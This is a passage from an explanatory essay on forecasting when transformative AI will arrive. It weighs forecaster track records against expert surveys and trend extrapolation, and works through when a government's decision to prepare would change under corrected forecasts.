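Another remedy is to give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends identifying them through frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It reports that this weighting can make forecasts substantially more accurate, but that extending it to long-range questions is an unsolved problem.

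Performance weights gave better-calibrated answers than equal weights in both of Kallen and Cooke's example panels. In the panel of five property managers, the best weighting put all the weight on one manager. However, Kallen and Cooke used the same questions to identify the best manager and to score the weighting, which biases the comparison in favor of performance weights.

It isn't clear which kind of forecaster has the best record on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in Steinhardt's experiment the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, experts underestimated it more than the forecasters did. Both findings could be true, since Steinhardt is only one expert.

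A good record of predicting technology may also be weak evidence of skill at predicting anything else. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Transformative AI depends partly on laws, wars and public opinion, so his success with chatbots is a better reason to trust his dates for AI capabilities than his dates for their effects.

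In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear relation to views on long-run risk. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, found similarly little relation between people's skill at guessing their colleagues' answers and their other beliefs. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. But skill at guessing colleagues' answers is a poor substitute for skill at forecasting events.

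The same doubt applies to forecasts made by AI. Specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), but researchers don't yet know how quickly that accuracy declines on other kinds of question. For now, track records are a good reason to prefer some forecasts about the next year or two, but only a weak reason to prefer one forecast about 2040 over another.

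### Mixing surveys with trends

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* advises cautious readers to give trends in test scores and revenue more weight than expert surveys about AI's economic effects, partly because the experts may not have thought much about economic growth. Evidence from other fields gives this advice decent support. Simple formulas gave better ranges than energy experts did, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

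Choosing a trend is difficult because different trends give different dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extended several measures of how much AI helps with AI research, and got dates between 2027 and mid-2028 for fully automated researchers. Erdil used economic trends and estimated about a decade for the automation of remote work. Suppose a reader gives half the weight to the survey distribution with a 20-year median and half to a trend. If the trend has a median of five years, the chance of transformative AI within five years is 29%, the average of 8% from the survey and 50% from the trend. If the trend has a median of ten years, its five-year chance is 24%, and the average is 16%.

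Several trends may agree and still be wrong for the same reason. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used three methods to forecast when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. The methods used the length of task that AI could complete, how much it sped up programmers, and company revenue. They gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three methods fed into the same model of AI progress, and within three months METR's report did not match the model's predictions.

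One commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objected that a trend is not evidence without an explanation of why it should continue. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 24 times the world's current annual output. Another reader replied that the trend does not need to last that long, because a few trillion dollars of revenue would already suggest that AI was doing much of the world's office work. The objection is decisive against extending a curve for decades but weaker against extending it for a year or two. It is also no reason to trust a survey date instead.

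### When a correction changes a decision

Suppose a government can prepare for transformative AI now at a cost of C. If it doesn't prepare and transformative AI comes within five years, it will suffer an avoidable loss of L. If the chance of that is p, preparing is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ L

If the loss would be ten times the cost of preparing, the government should prepare when the chance is above 10%. The unadjusted forecast in the worked example gives 8%, so it would wait. Halving the median or widening the range would raise the chance above 10%, and so would the modest correction from 20 years to 17, though only just. If the loss would be 50 times the cost, the government should prepare at any chance above 2%, so it should act even if it moves the median to a later date. If the loss would be only twice the cost, none of these corrections would justify preparing. For the adjustments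 in the table, arguing about experts' bias is therefore useful only when the loss is about four to 27 times the cost.

Waiting for better evidence isn't safe, because the uncertainty may last until transformative AI arrives. Ord compares a minister who picks the most convenient credible date to a mayor who carries on as usual after hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year.

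Preparing too soon can waste money, and plans made for today's companies and governments may be useless by 2035. If people who warned of an early date turn out to be wrong, the public may also ignore their later warnings. So an official who privately plans for a 10% or 20% chance of early arrival should be careful not to announce an early date.

For long projects, a correction usually matters much less. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, even though Ord might later regret writing it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, rather than to maximise impact, as a common mistake. In the worked example, halving the median triples the chance of transformative AI within five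 years but lowers the expected value of a five-year project by only 18%, so a project that was twice as good as the next best option is still the better choice.

That calculation leaves out any extra value of acting early. Ord thinks AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which is another reason to do some of it immediately. One reader who accepted Ord's broad range still thought most people should focus on the possibility that transformative AI comes soon.
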